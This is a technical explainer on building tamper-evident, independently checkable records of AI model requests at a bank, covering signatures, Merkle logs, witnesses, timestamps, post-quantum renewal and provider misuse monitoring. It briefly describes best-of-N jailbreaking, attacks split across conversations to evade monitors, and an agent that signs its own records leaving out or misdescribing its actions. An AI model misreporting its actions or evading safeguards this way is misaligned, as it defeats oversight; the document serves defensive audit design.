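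The record also has to tie an approval to what the person approved. In Wang's example, an agent can publish code with the command `git push origin main`, or get the same effect by wrapping it in a second command, `bash -c "git push origin main"`. CAVA gives both the same fingerprint, so an approval of one covers the other but not a different action. A written prompt has no comparable standard form, so the bank could instead hash the task description that the manager approved. The hash would identify the task but would not prove that the agent kept to it.

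| | Ojewale and colleagues | Sharif | Abak | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record covers | A life-cycle event, such as a deployment or a request | One step by an agent | One stage, from decision to effect | One action |
| Person | A general `actor` field | Only someone who overrides the agent | No dedicated core field described | Not part of the fingerprint |
| Permission | Approval events | Optional reference to a policy | Basis for the decision | Approval tied to the fingerprint |
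| Model | In every event | Optional | No core field described | Not part of the fingerprint |
| Content | Hashes, with an optional preview | Optional hashes; raw text banned | Hashes of input and output | A standard description of the action |
| Refusal | An event when a safety filter acts | "Denied", with optional reasons | "Block" and related decisions | A policy decision tied to the fingerprint |
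| Signature | Optional | Optional | Needed above the lowest assurance level | Optional |

### Why the record needs one canonical form

A signature protects an exact sequence of bytes, but the same information can be written as many different sequences. Most of these designs use JSON, a text format for structured data. Suppose the gateway writes this:

```json
{"model": "restricted-model", "max_tokens": 4000}
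```

The bank's archive might read the record and later export it like this:

```json
{"max_tokens":4e3,"model":"restricted-model"}
```

Both texts contain the same model name and the same limit, since 4e3 is another way of writing 4,000. But the first is 49 bytes long and the second is 45, so their SHA-256 hashes differ. A signature on the first would fail when checked against the second, even though nobody had tampered with either.

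Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, set out rules that turn both texts into the same bytes. The software removes spaces between elements, sorts the field names, writes each number and string in one fixed way, and encodes the result in UTF-8, a standard encoding for text. Both examples become this 46-byte text:

```json
{"max_tokens":4000,"model":"restricted-model"}
```

The signer signs this canonical form, and anyone checking the signature first converts their own copy to the same form. Sharif and Abak both require this method. RFC 8785 is in the IETF's publication series for information only and is not an internet standard.

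The method treats numbers as ordinary floating-point values, which cannot represent every large whole number. A request numbered 9007199254740993 would become 9007199254740992, so two different requests could have the same number in the signed form. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing long numbers as text. The method also leaves text values unchanged, so the parties have to agree on one time format. Otherwise, "14:03:07Z" and "14:03:07.000Z" stay different even though they mean the same time.

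They also need to agree on exactly which bytes the signature covers. When the outside developer wrote software for the older version of AIREP, the specification could reasonably be read in more than one way on this point, and the project's verifiers rejected signatures based on the other readings. The current version specifies the exact bytes. It also puts the version and the type of record in front of the data before hashing, so nobody can pass off the hash of one type of record as the hash of another.

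A designer can avoid canonical forms by signing the original bytes and storing them unchanged. This is simpler, but every system that handles the record then has to preserve those bytes.

### A sample record for the bank

The record below combines these choices. The gateway writes it after the provider responds. The names are invented, and most of each hash and the signature is left out.

```json
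{
  "record_id": "gw-20260602-1877",
  "opening_record": "gw-20260602-1874",
  "request_id": "req-6b41d9",
  "attempt": 1,
  "received_at": "2026-06-02T14:03:06.410Z",
  "sent_at": "2026-06-02T14:03:06.950Z",
  "answered_at": "2026-06-02T14:03:21.300Z",
  "actor": "scanning-agent-02",
  "earlier_agents": ["planning-agent-01"],
  "on_behalf_of": {
    "issuer": "login.bank.example",
    "id": "analyst-7f3a"
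  },
  "organisation": "bank.example",
  "token_id": "token-58c1",
  "grant": {
    "id": "grant-0017",
    "terms_hash": "sha256:c80e...",
    "special_access": true
  },
  "purpose": {
    "stated": "test of supplier's defences",
    "consent": "consent-2214"
  },
  "approval": {
    "by": "manager-51c8",
    "at": "2026-06-02T13:40:00.000Z",
    "task_hash": "sha256:77d1..."
  },
  "model": {
    "requested": "restricted-model",
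    "reported": "restricted-model-2026-05-28",
    "config_hash": "sha256:0b6a..."
  },
  "content": {
    "request_hash": "sha256:e4f9...",
    "response_hash": "sha256:1a53...",
    "stored_as": "archive-9/req-6b41d9"
  },
  "outcome": { "status": "answered", "stopped_by": null },
  "provider_receipt": "sha256:5d20...",
  "previous_record": "sha256:92be...",
  "signer": "gateway.bank.example/key-4",
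  "signature": "..."
}
```

The `provider_receipt` field holds the hash of the provider's signed statement about the exchange, if the provider supplies one. The `previous_record` field links the record to the one before it, which helps expose later changes.

The gateway signs everything, but it has first-hand knowledge of only some of the fields.

| Fields | Who can vouch for them | Where an investigator would check |
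|---|---|---|
| Request identifier and attempt | The gateway, and any other party that logged them | The cloud platform's and provider's logs |
| Times | The gateway, and the provider for when the request arrived | The provider's log, allowing for clock error |
| Analyst, agents and token | The bank's authorisation server, which issued the token | The server's entry for token-58c1 |
| Organisation | The bank's personnel office | Staff records for 2 June |
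| Grant | The provider for the terms, and the bank for who was on the approved team | A dated copy of the terms and the bank's settings |
| Purpose and consent | The analyst for the stated purpose, and the supplier for its consent | The supplier |
| Approval | The manager | The manager and the approved task description |
| Model requested and configuration | The gateway, and the provider for what reached it | The saved configuration file |
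| Model reported | Only the provider | The provider's signed statement |
| Request and response hashes | The gateway, and the provider if no intermediary changed the text | The archived text |
| Outcome | Whichever party answered or blocked the request | That party's log |

### Who should sign

The simplest arrangement is for the provider alone to sign a record of each request. The provider has the best evidence of which model answered and when, but it can record only what the gateway sent about the analyst, which may be nothing. A record signed only by the provider is also weak evidence in a dispute about the provider's own conduct, such as whether it switched models without notice.

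The home organisation, here the bank, could countersign the provider's record after adding the analyst's identifier. Both companies would then be committed to the same text, and neither could later produce a different version of what it signed. But the bank's signature would also cover the model version, which the bank cannot check, so the countersignature should specify which fields the bank vouches for. If the bank disagreed with the provider's record, it would presumably refuse to sign, leaving no agreed record in the cases where one is most needed.

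In the third arrangement, each company signs its own record, which includes the shared request identifier. Kühlewind and Birkholz base their architecture on this arrangement. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The request passes through a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and separate records from each would help show which one made the mistake.

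With separate records, an investigator can see and ask about conflicts if the provider and the gateway recorded different model versions. Keeping the records separate also means the provider does not have to learn the analyst's name. The arrangement fails if the cloud platform drops the identifier or if one company loses its record.

For the bank, I would not choose countersigning, because separate records with a receipt provide most of its benefits.

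The gateway stores the hash of the provider's signed statement in its own record, so the bank's signature also confirms which statement it received. The provider does not have to wait for the bank, and each company vouches only for what it observed.

The bank also has to decide which of its systems signs the records. An agent that signs its own records could leave out or misdescribe what it did. Sharif accepts self-signing only at the two lowest of five trust levels, and recommends a separate component with its own key for the other three. AGTP-LOG, another draft on the website of the IETF (2026), gives the signing key to the platform that runs the log, so an agent cannot forge its own trail. The bank's gateway can be the signer because it is separate from the scanning agent, though the gateway's operators could still misuse its key.

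Anyone who checks the signature needs to know who owns the key. The investigator has to get the bank's key from a source they already trust. Abak does not accept a public key included in the record as proof of ownership, because a forger could include one too. Two different keys also do not prove that two parties signed, since one company can hold both.

Revoking a key can also cast doubt on older records. If the bank revoked the gateway's key in September after a theft, Abak's rules would no longer treat the June record as authenticated, because a thief could have backdated it. Independent proof of when the record existed would help to resolve that doubt.

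### When a signed record is false

Suppose a gateway operator wants to protect the analyst and writes a colleague's identifier, "analyst-19be", in the record instead of the analyst's. The gateway signs the record, and the signature is valid. Abak states that someone with a valid key can sign a false report. A critic could fairly conclude that the cryptography protects whatever the gateway's operators choose to write.

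The signature still has some value, because it ties the false statement to the gateway's key and prevents the operator from changing the statement later without detection. The investigator can also use the other fields to test the statement. The record refers to token-58c1, which the bank's authorisation server issued for analyst-7f3a. To hide the switch, the operator would need a token that the server had issued for the colleague at a suitable time and for the same agents, or would have to alter the server's log as well. A false model name would likewise conflict with the provider's signed statement.

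This works only for facts that someone else recorded independently. Only the analyst can vouch for their real purpose, and a manager may have approved the task without reading it. The gateway can also avoid signing anything false by writing no record. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude.

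*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes collecting the independent evidence before the action happens. A central service gives the planned action a random identifier and lists the facts to be checked. A separate source checks each fact and signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time. The service allows the action only if every signature is valid, no answer has expired and the facts satisfy a fixed policy. Because each signed answer includes the identifier, nobody can reuse the answer for another action.

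At the bank, the personnel system could confirm that the analyst still worked there, the authorisation server could confirm who had started the agent, and the approval system could confirm that the manager had approved the task. The gateway's operators could not forge these confirmations without the other systems' keys. If a signed confirmation could be up to five minutes old, a dismissal at 14:01 might still go unnoticed at 14:03, so facts that change suddenly need a shorter limit or a second check.

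Salfeld-Nebgen has built only a proof of concept, and acknowledges that a source can sign a false statement and that collecting several answers may cost too much for routine work. The bank could use the method only for the restricted model. For other requests, the authorisation server's log could serve as the independent record, as long as the gateway's operators cannot edit it or use the server's key.

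## Making the record tamper-evident and fixing its time

Signatures cannot stop the gateway's operators from replacing a record, because the gateway signs its own records. In August they could write a new version of the analyst's record, date it 2 June and sign it with the same key. To make the replacement detectable, the bank has to link its records together and give outsiders something to compare them with.

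### A chain of three records

The sample record of the analyst's request was number 1877 in the gateway's log for 2 June. Its `previous_record` field holds the hash of record 1876, and record 1878 holds the hash of record 1877. With invented hashes cut to four characters, this part of the chain looks like this:

| Record | Previous record's hash | User | This record's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1876 | 5c07 | analyst-40d2 | 92be |
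| 1877 | 92be | analyst-7f3a | 3fa7 |
| 1878 | 3fa7 | analyst-c815 | d410 |

Suppose an operator changes "analyst-7f3a" to "analyst-19be" in record 1877. The record's hash changes from 3fa7 to, say, e61c. Record 1878 still contains 3fa7, so anyone who recomputes the hashes finds a mismatch between the two records.

An operator who controls the whole log can repair the mismatch. They put e61c into record 1878, which changes that record's hash, so they must then correct record 1879 and continue to the newest record, re-signing each one. The gateway writes two records for each of its 4,312 requests that day. At Sharif's estimate of 2 milliseconds per record, rebuilding the whole day's log would take about 17 seconds, and the new chain would pass every check.

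The bank can prevent this by giving the latest hash to an outside party. Suppose the gateway sends its newest hash to the bank's external auditor every hour. Each hash depends on all the records before it, so the hash the auditor receives at 15:00 covers everything the gateway has written by then. If an operator rebuilds the chain in August, its hash at that point won't match the auditor's copy, which will reveal the change. The auditor doesn't need to see any of the records. But an operator who rewrote record 1877 at 14:30, before the next hash was sent, would escape detection, so the bank may want to send the hash every minute for a restricted model.

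### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

A chain is awkward when the investigator needs only one record. To connect record 1877 to the auditor's hash, the bank would have to hand over every record from 14:03 to 15:00, including those about other analysts.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records separately, then hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, called the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define such a tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, and note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. Sigstore's log also lets outsiders check its entries. For four of the gateway's records, the tree looks like this:

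```
                root
              /      \
            g          h
          /   \      /   \
         a     b    c     d
         |     |    |     |
       1875  1876  1877  1878
```

The hashes of the four records are a, b, c and d. The hash of a and b together is g, the hash of c and d is h, and the hash of g and h is the root. Before hashing, Laurie and colleagues add a byte with the value 0 in front of each record and a byte with the value 1 in front of each pair of hashes. Without this difference, someone could pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

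To prove that record 1877 is in the tree, the bank gives the investigator the record and two hashes, d and g. These two hashes are the inclusion proof. The investigator checks it as follows:

1. Hash record 1877 to get c.
2. Hash c and d together to get h.
3. Hash g and h together, and compare the result with the root that the auditor holds.

If the bank had changed the analyst's identifier, c, h and the root would all be different. The investigator learns nothing about the other three records except their number and position.

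Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. With a million records, the proof needs 20 hashes, because 2 to the 20th power is just over a million. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so the proof is 640 bytes.

### Consistency proofs

The auditor also needs to know that the log has only grown since the last check. Suppose the auditor stored the root when the tree held the first three records, so that root was the hash of g and c. After the gateway adds record 1878, it sends the auditor c, d and g as a consistency proof. The auditor combines g and c to get the old root, then combines all three to get the new one.

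If an operator had changed record 1876 in the meantime, b and g would be different, so the operator could not find hashes that produced both the old and new roots. For a log of a million records, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes, so the auditor could check the log every minute without copying it.

### One log with two histories

These proofs work only if everyone uses the same root. A dishonest operator could keep two trees, showing the auditor one with the analyst's identifier in record 1877 and the investigator one with the colleague's. Both would receive valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the remedy to other specifications.

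The auditor and the investigator may not know of each other, so they can't rely on comparing roots directly. Independent witnesses can routinely check that a log's roots are consistent. A witness is an organisation that stores the latest root it has accepted from a log. When the operator publishes a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. The investigator accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

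Suppose a log has five witnesses and the investigator requires four signatures. To pass off two conflicting histories, an operator would need eight signatures, four on each, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness never signs both, because neither history extends the other, so at least three witnesses would have to be dishonest. More generally, with *n* witnesses and *k* required signatures, at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses would have to be dishonest.

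If the investigator required only three of the five signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough to defeat the check. Requiring all five would be safest, but the log would stall whenever one witness was offline. Four of five is a reasonable compromise for the bank. The model provider, the cloud platform and the auditor could each act as a witness. The work requires little storage and no access to the records, but it does not include checking whether a record is true.

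### SCITT and its receipts

If every company designed its own log, an investigator would need different software for each one. The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) has therefore defined a common architecture. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, published it in June as RFC 9943. They designed it for supply chains, such as the series of companies that contribute to a piece of software, but the bank could use it for evidence records:

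1. The gateway, as the issuer, signs a statement that contains the hash of an evidence record.
2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, which checks it against a registration policy. The policy might accept only issuers that the service knows.
3. The service adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log includes the statement.
4. The gateway stores the receipt with the record. The investigator can check it later without contacting the service, given the service's public key.

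Each statement has one issuer, which suits a setup where the bank, the cloud platform and the provider each sign their own records. The bank should choose a service it does not run itself. It should also register hashes rather than full records, because a shared log of full records would reveal who was testing whose defences. A service with a loose registration policy may check little more than the signature.

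The architecture is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, but other parts are unfinished. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the specification for submitting statements and collecting receipts was with the RFC Editor for final editing in late November 2026. The IETF's steering group was due to consider one receipt format on 17 December, and a second was a new working-group draft.

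The same page lists 39 related drafts that the working group has not adopted. About half mention AI or agents in their titles, including one on recording AI refusals. In *draft-ietf-scitt-architecture-20 telechat Iotdir review*, Livingood judged an earlier version of the architecture well worth pursuing but expected its practicality to become clear only in later documents. Its practicality for records of AI use is still unclear. The bank could adopt the architecture now, but it would have to choose its own record format and might have to change it later.

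### Proving that a record existed by a certain time

The times in the sample record come from the gateway's clock, which its operators can set. A trusted timestamp adds a time from an independent party. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the usual method, known as RFC 3161. The gateway sends the hash of its record to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number. The authority never sees the record, and the token does not identify the bank. The gateway can include a random number in its request and check that the token repeats it, so that nobody can substitute an old token.

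The token proves that the record existed by a certain time. It can also give the accuracy of the authority's clock. If the token for record 1877 gives 14:03:22.0, accurate to half a second, the record existed by 14:03:22.5.

Tokens do not always establish which of two records came first. If each token is accurate to within half a second, their times must normally be more than a second apart to show the order. An authority can remove this requirement by guaranteeing that its tokens' times always follow the order in which it issued them.

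### Proving that a record is no older than a certain time

A timestamp does not show that the record was new when it was timestamped. The gateway's operators could have written it in May, dated it in June, and waited until that date to have it timestamped.

To rule this out, the gateway can include a public value that nobody could have predicted. A randomness beacon is a service that publishes a new random value at regular intervals, such as every minute, and keeps an archive of past values. If the record contains the value that the beacon first published at 14:03:00, the gateway must have completed the record after that, unless someone leaked the value. Together with the timestamp, this gives a two-sided interval:

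14:03:00 ≤ completion of the record ≤ 14:03:22.5

The interval is 22.5 seconds wide. The gateway's own times are far more precise, but unlike the interval, they are useful only if the gateway's clock was right and its operators were honest.

It applies only to the record, however, and the gateway could have sent the request that morning and written the record at 14:03. To fix the time of the exchange itself, the gateway could put the beacon's value into the request, for example in the metadata. If the provider's signed statement covers the hash of the whole request, the provider must have signed the statement after 14:03:00. A timestamp on the statement gives the later limit. The bank could then get the interval wrong only if the beacon's operator, the provider or the timestamping authority helped it or made a mistake.

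Timestamping each of the 8,624 daily records separately may be expensive. The gateway could instead build a Merkle tree of each minute's records and have only the root timestamped. The later limit for record 1877 would then move to about 14:04, widening the interval to about a minute. RFC 4998 (Gondrom et al., 2007), a standard for long-term archives, also uses one timestamp for a group of records. The bank could later delete one record from the group and still prove the age of the rest.

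### Events that nobody recorded

Merkle trees, witnesses and timestamps protect only the records they receive, so they share the weakness that Dai and colleagues found in hash chains. The bank needs other methods to detect a request that the gateway never recorded.

Sequence numbers help reveal when someone has removed a record after numbering it. A log that jumps from 1876 to 1878 is missing a record. But if the gateway numbers only the records it writes, an unrecorded request leaves no gap. The provider could make these omissions visible by numbering the requests it receives from each customer and including the number in its signed reply. The bank's log for 2 June would then have to contain every number from 1 to 4,312.

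The bank and the provider could also compare totals every hour, while both still have the details, by exchanging signed counts and the signed roots of their logs. If the counts differed, they could look for the missing entry that day instead of six months later, and the signed roots would make it hard for either company to add an entry afterwards. A request that leaves the gateway at 14:59:59.9 may reach the provider at 15:00:00.1, so they should use the provider's sequence numbers, not their own clocks, to mark where each hour ends. Requests that the gateway's screening model blocks need a separate count, which the provider cannot confirm.

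A stricter method makes the record a condition of getting an answer. Before forwarding the request, the gateway registers its opening record with an outside log and receives a receipt. It sends the receipt with the request, and the provider releases an answer only if the receipt is valid and matches that request. The provider would have to build this check into its service. Certificate Transparency takes a similar approach to website certificates. Laurie and colleagues intend browsers eventually to reject any certificate that is missing from the logs, which would force the companies that issue certificates to log every one.

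The closing record needs a similar rule. A component that the gateway's operators do not control could withhold the answer from the agent until the log has accepted the closing record. It could also check that the record's hash matches the answer.

Both rules add delay, and an outage at the log would stop the bank's work. A log can reduce the delay, as certificate logs do, by immediately returning a signed timestamp that commits its operator to adding the entry soon. If the entry never appears, the timestamp is evidence against the operator. The bank could require receipts for the restricted model and let ordinary requests proceed without them.

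### Stolen keys

Suppose a thief copied the gateway's signing key in August and the bank revoked it in September. A timestamp on the June record's signature removes the doubt that this casts on the record, if the gateway obtained it at the time. Adams and colleagues recommend getting the token within minutes or hours of signing. An investigator can later use it to check the signature:

1. The token must be valid and must cover this particular signature.
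2. The token's time must fall within the validity period of the certificate for the gateway's key.
3. If the bank has revoked the certificate, the revocation must be later than the token's time.

The June record passes because its timestamp is older than the revocation. It also predates the theft, so the thief could not have made it. But a record that the thief forged and had timestamped in August would pass the same check. The bank therefore needs to find out when the theft happened and treat any later records as doubtful, even if they predate the revocation.

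A thief might also steal the timestamping authority's key and issue tokens with false dates. Adams and colleagues warn that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, including old ones. A complete list of the tokens the authority issued may help separate real tokens from forgeries. A second token from another authority is a better safeguard for the bank, because it doesn't depend on the first authority's records.

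When an authority retires its key for ordinary reasons and revokes the certificate, its old tokens remain valid if it gives a reason such as "superseded", but everyone has to treat them all as invalid if it gives no reason. The bank should therefore save the revocation information with each token.

### Renewing old evidence

Cryptographic algorithms weaken as computers get faster and mathematicians find better attacks. Under RFC 4998, the IETF's *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an archive therefore obtains a new timestamp before the old one becomes unreliable. This renewal covers the data and all its earlier timestamps. An investigator in 2036 would first check the newest timestamp, using methods that were still secure. If it was valid, it would prove that the older timestamps existed before anyone could forge them.

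Brandner and Hunter (2004), in an early draft of *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, distinguish two procedures:

| Procedure | When the archive needs it | What the archive does |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp renewal | The timestamp's signature algorithm is weakening or its certificate is about to expire | Hashes the old timestamp and has it timestamped again |
| Hash-tree renewal | The hash function is weakening | Hashes the original data again with a stronger function, together with the old timestamps, and has the result timestamped |

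The bank would not have to write this software itself. Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* documents functions for both procedures in an existing cryptographic library.

Hash-tree renewal requires the original data, which may be a problem under zero data retention. The evidence record contains only a SHA-256 hash of the analyst's prompt. If the bank and the provider had both deleted the prompt, nobody could hash it again with a stronger function. If SHA-256 later became weak enough, someone might produce a different prompt that matched the old hash, and nobody could tell from the record which prompt the analyst had sent.

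### The December 2026 announcements

On 2 December 2026, six months after the analyst's request, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly warned of weaknesses in cryptography that many organisations still use (Matishak and Martin, 2026). AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some current systems, but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

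Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They confirmed that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and said they are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematical structures on which some post-quantum algorithms depend. NIST (2026) had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its standards.

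*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many everyday digital signatures depend on, are probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. The NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes these curves but leaves out RSA, an older method, and P-384, a larger curve. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin is also suspicious of some elliptic curves.

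In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure. The NSA was already calling for P-384, or RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, before this advisory, so its list might look the same without a new attack. Hurst is right that the public wording does not settle the matter. The bank should still plan for the possibility that Valsorda is correct, because losing its evidence would be much worse than having to renew it.

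Suppose the gateway signed the June record with Ed25519, a common signature method that uses one of the suspect curves. If forgery became practical, an attacker could make a false record with a June date and a valid signature without stealing the key. The genuine signature would still verify, but it would no longer show which record was real.

The announcements do not show that anyone has forged a signature this way, and they give no reason to reject the June record now. They also do not give a date before which old signatures are certainly safe. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, and someone else could have found the underlying weaknesses earlier because they have always existed.

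The hashes may provide some protection even if the signatures fail. The NSA's list covers key exchange, signatures and certificates, but not hash functions such as SHA-256. If the auditor stored the gateway's root at 15:00 on 2 June, a record forged in December would not match that root. The auditor could testify to when it received the root without relying on a signature.

The bank can also still strengthen the old signatures by getting a new timestamp before forgery becomes practical, whereas better encryption cannot protect an encrypted message that an adversary has already copied. The new timestamp should cover the June record, its signature, its receipt, its old timestamps and the saved revocation information. Ideally, the authority would sign it with ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard. Where that is not yet possible, Valsorda suggests 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap. A signature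 using a 256-bit curve would have the same suspected weakness as the old ones.

The gateway needs a new key with a stronger algorithm to sign new records. Forgeries under the old key can still pass if the investigator's software accepts anything signed with it. Hurst describes the same problem with certificates, where people who trust both an old and a new authority remain exposed to forgeries under the old one. The software should accept records signed with the old key only if they have a reliable timestamp from before the changeover or match a root that an outside party stored at the time.

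Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, while British guidance, according to Hurst, sets a deadline of 1 January 2031 for the most important work. The bank should not wait until 2031 to renew its signatures, because a new timestamp cannot remove doubts about forgeries someone could already have made.

Newer algorithms can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any system in production. If the bank expects to need its records for ten years, it could have each batch timestamped by two authorities that use unrelated algorithms, so that a single new attack would be unlikely to weaken both.

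## Deciding who keeps the record and who may read it

The June record holds only a hash of the analyst's prompt, however well the bank protects it. An investigator needs the prompt's text to know what the analyst was doing, and whoever keeps that text can also read, leak or destroy it.

The model provider can keep the text, the customer can keep it, or each can keep part of the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI offered versions of all three arrangements in 2026.

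### Misuse spread over many requests

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had zero data retention on everything else. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Software that checks each request and then discards it cannot detect the series. Stolen customer credentials are also hard to detect without a record of normal traffic to compare against.

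OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described the same problem to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. In her example, someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Together, the questions may point to an attack. But the bank's analysts also ask such questions in an ordinary week, so a monitor that catches the attacker will probably flag the analysts too.

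The companies' announcements give no figures for how many attacks stored text has exposed, but the basic argument is sound. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an industry analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some information over time. It could store less than the full text, such as a topic label for each request, but then nobody could check later whether the labels were right. If a monitor keeps text for 30 days, it will never hold both steps of an attack carried out six weeks apart.

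### Customers who cannot let others hold the text

A bank may have to notify its customers and change its contracts before a new company can store its prompts. Some rules also limit who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. These objections come from Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which describes talks with more than 100 organisations, including the largest US banks. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that European companies find it awkward to approve storage by the provider under data protection law.

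Anthropic expected the 30-day rule to be unpopular and a risk to its business, but called it essential. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing. On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until that was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 with zero data retention.

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
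|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text lies | With Anthropic, or with the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform | In storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers in a second version | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic on its own platform, though eligible customers can supply a key | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this |
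| What the monitor reads | Up to 30 days of prompts and outputs | The text of related interactions | A rolling window of traffic |
| Who receives alerts | Anthropic, where a few approved reviewers may read flagged text | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only the category and severity | The customer |
| Rollout by December 2026 | In force since 9 June | Documented as an option for approved customers | In public beta since late November |

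### How the customer-held versions work

In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems scan the stored text for patterns, but OpenAI's staff cannot open it, even after an alert. The customer investigates and can choose to share material with OpenAI, for example to appeal against a suspension. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for manual review, because US law requires it to report them.

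The monitor has to decrypt the text to read it, so the promise depends on what prevents OpenAI's staff from reading the text while it is decrypted. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its guide to data controls now refers customers to the paper's Appendix A for details of the version OpenAI stores itself. A bank should check the paper for where decryption takes place, which software performs it and how an outsider can verify this. Gogia thinks the design is feasible but expects verification to be the hard part.

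Hardware attestation could help with verification because it lets a protected machine prove which monitoring software it has loaded. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes this kind of evidence and lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Every update changes the hash of the monitoring software, so customers must either approve each version or trust OpenAI's list of good ones.

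Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has three optional parts: storage in the customer's cloud account, encryption under the customer's key, and review without Anthropic's staff. An executive at Wells Fargo said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Anthropic says that when a customer supplies the key, the customer's cloud provider records every operation Anthropic performs with it. The customer then has a log, written by its cloud provider rather than Anthropic, of access to its text.

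Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer. The customer also has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that customers under this arrangement cannot submit batches of requests or run agents on Anthropic's agent service. The bank would have to run the scanning agent itself, but it would then hold the agent's logs.

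In *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, Kovacs (2026) reported that the public beta began in late November. Nobody has yet shown how well either company's system detects attacks or how many false alarms it raises. In *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, Popular AI (2026) objected in August that a compulsory copy in the customer's cloud is still a compulsory copy. That is right, and a thief or a court could still obtain it. But the move solves the problem for a bank that objects only to outsiders holding its data.

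### Why the bank needs its own archive anyway

Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic would have deleted the text of the analyst's request around 2 July, five months before the investigator arrived, but it could have kept flagged text for up to two years. If the investigator can still read the request in December, the request was probably flagged, and Anthropic will have deleted the unflagged requests before and after it that might have helped explain it.

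The bank can't count on getting its text back from the provider either. Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives customers records of activity on their accounts, does not supply prompts or responses from the developer platform. Gogia describes Private Safety Processing as a way to detect misuse, not as a forensic record. Even where the monitor's copy is in the bank's own storage, it is meant for detection, so the bank should test whether it can find a single request there by identifier six months later.

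### When the suspect holds the log

If the bank's head of security ordered the analyst to attack the other company, under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards the alert would go to the bank, perhaps to the security head's own team, and the text would be stored in an account where the bank can delete it. Private Safety Processing makes a cover-up harder because OpenAI learns the alert's category and severity and can act on them. But these provide little evidence, and OpenAI would depend on the bank for the rest.

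Both providers have reserved exceptions to the customer's control of the record. Anthropic's documentation allows it to keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years even under zero data retention. The bank's contract should establish how this applies to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, including whether flagged text can leave the bank's storage. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention for a particular customer on a given model if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read text that its software flags. OpenAI must give the customer written notice before the withdrawal, which protects honest customers from an unannounced change but also warns those misusing the model. The withdrawal doesn't recover anything the customer has already deleted.

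Three measures would make a dishonest customer's position harder:

- The bank keeps the text in locked storage. Large cloud services can lock a file until a set date so that even the account's administrators cannot delete it.
- The provider keeps a hash of each request and response. The bank could then refuse to produce the text, but it could not substitute a harmless one.
- An independent custodian, such as an audit firm, holds an encrypted second copy that it can open only with a court's permission.

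The third is expensive and creates another copy to protect, so it makes sense only for the restricted model.

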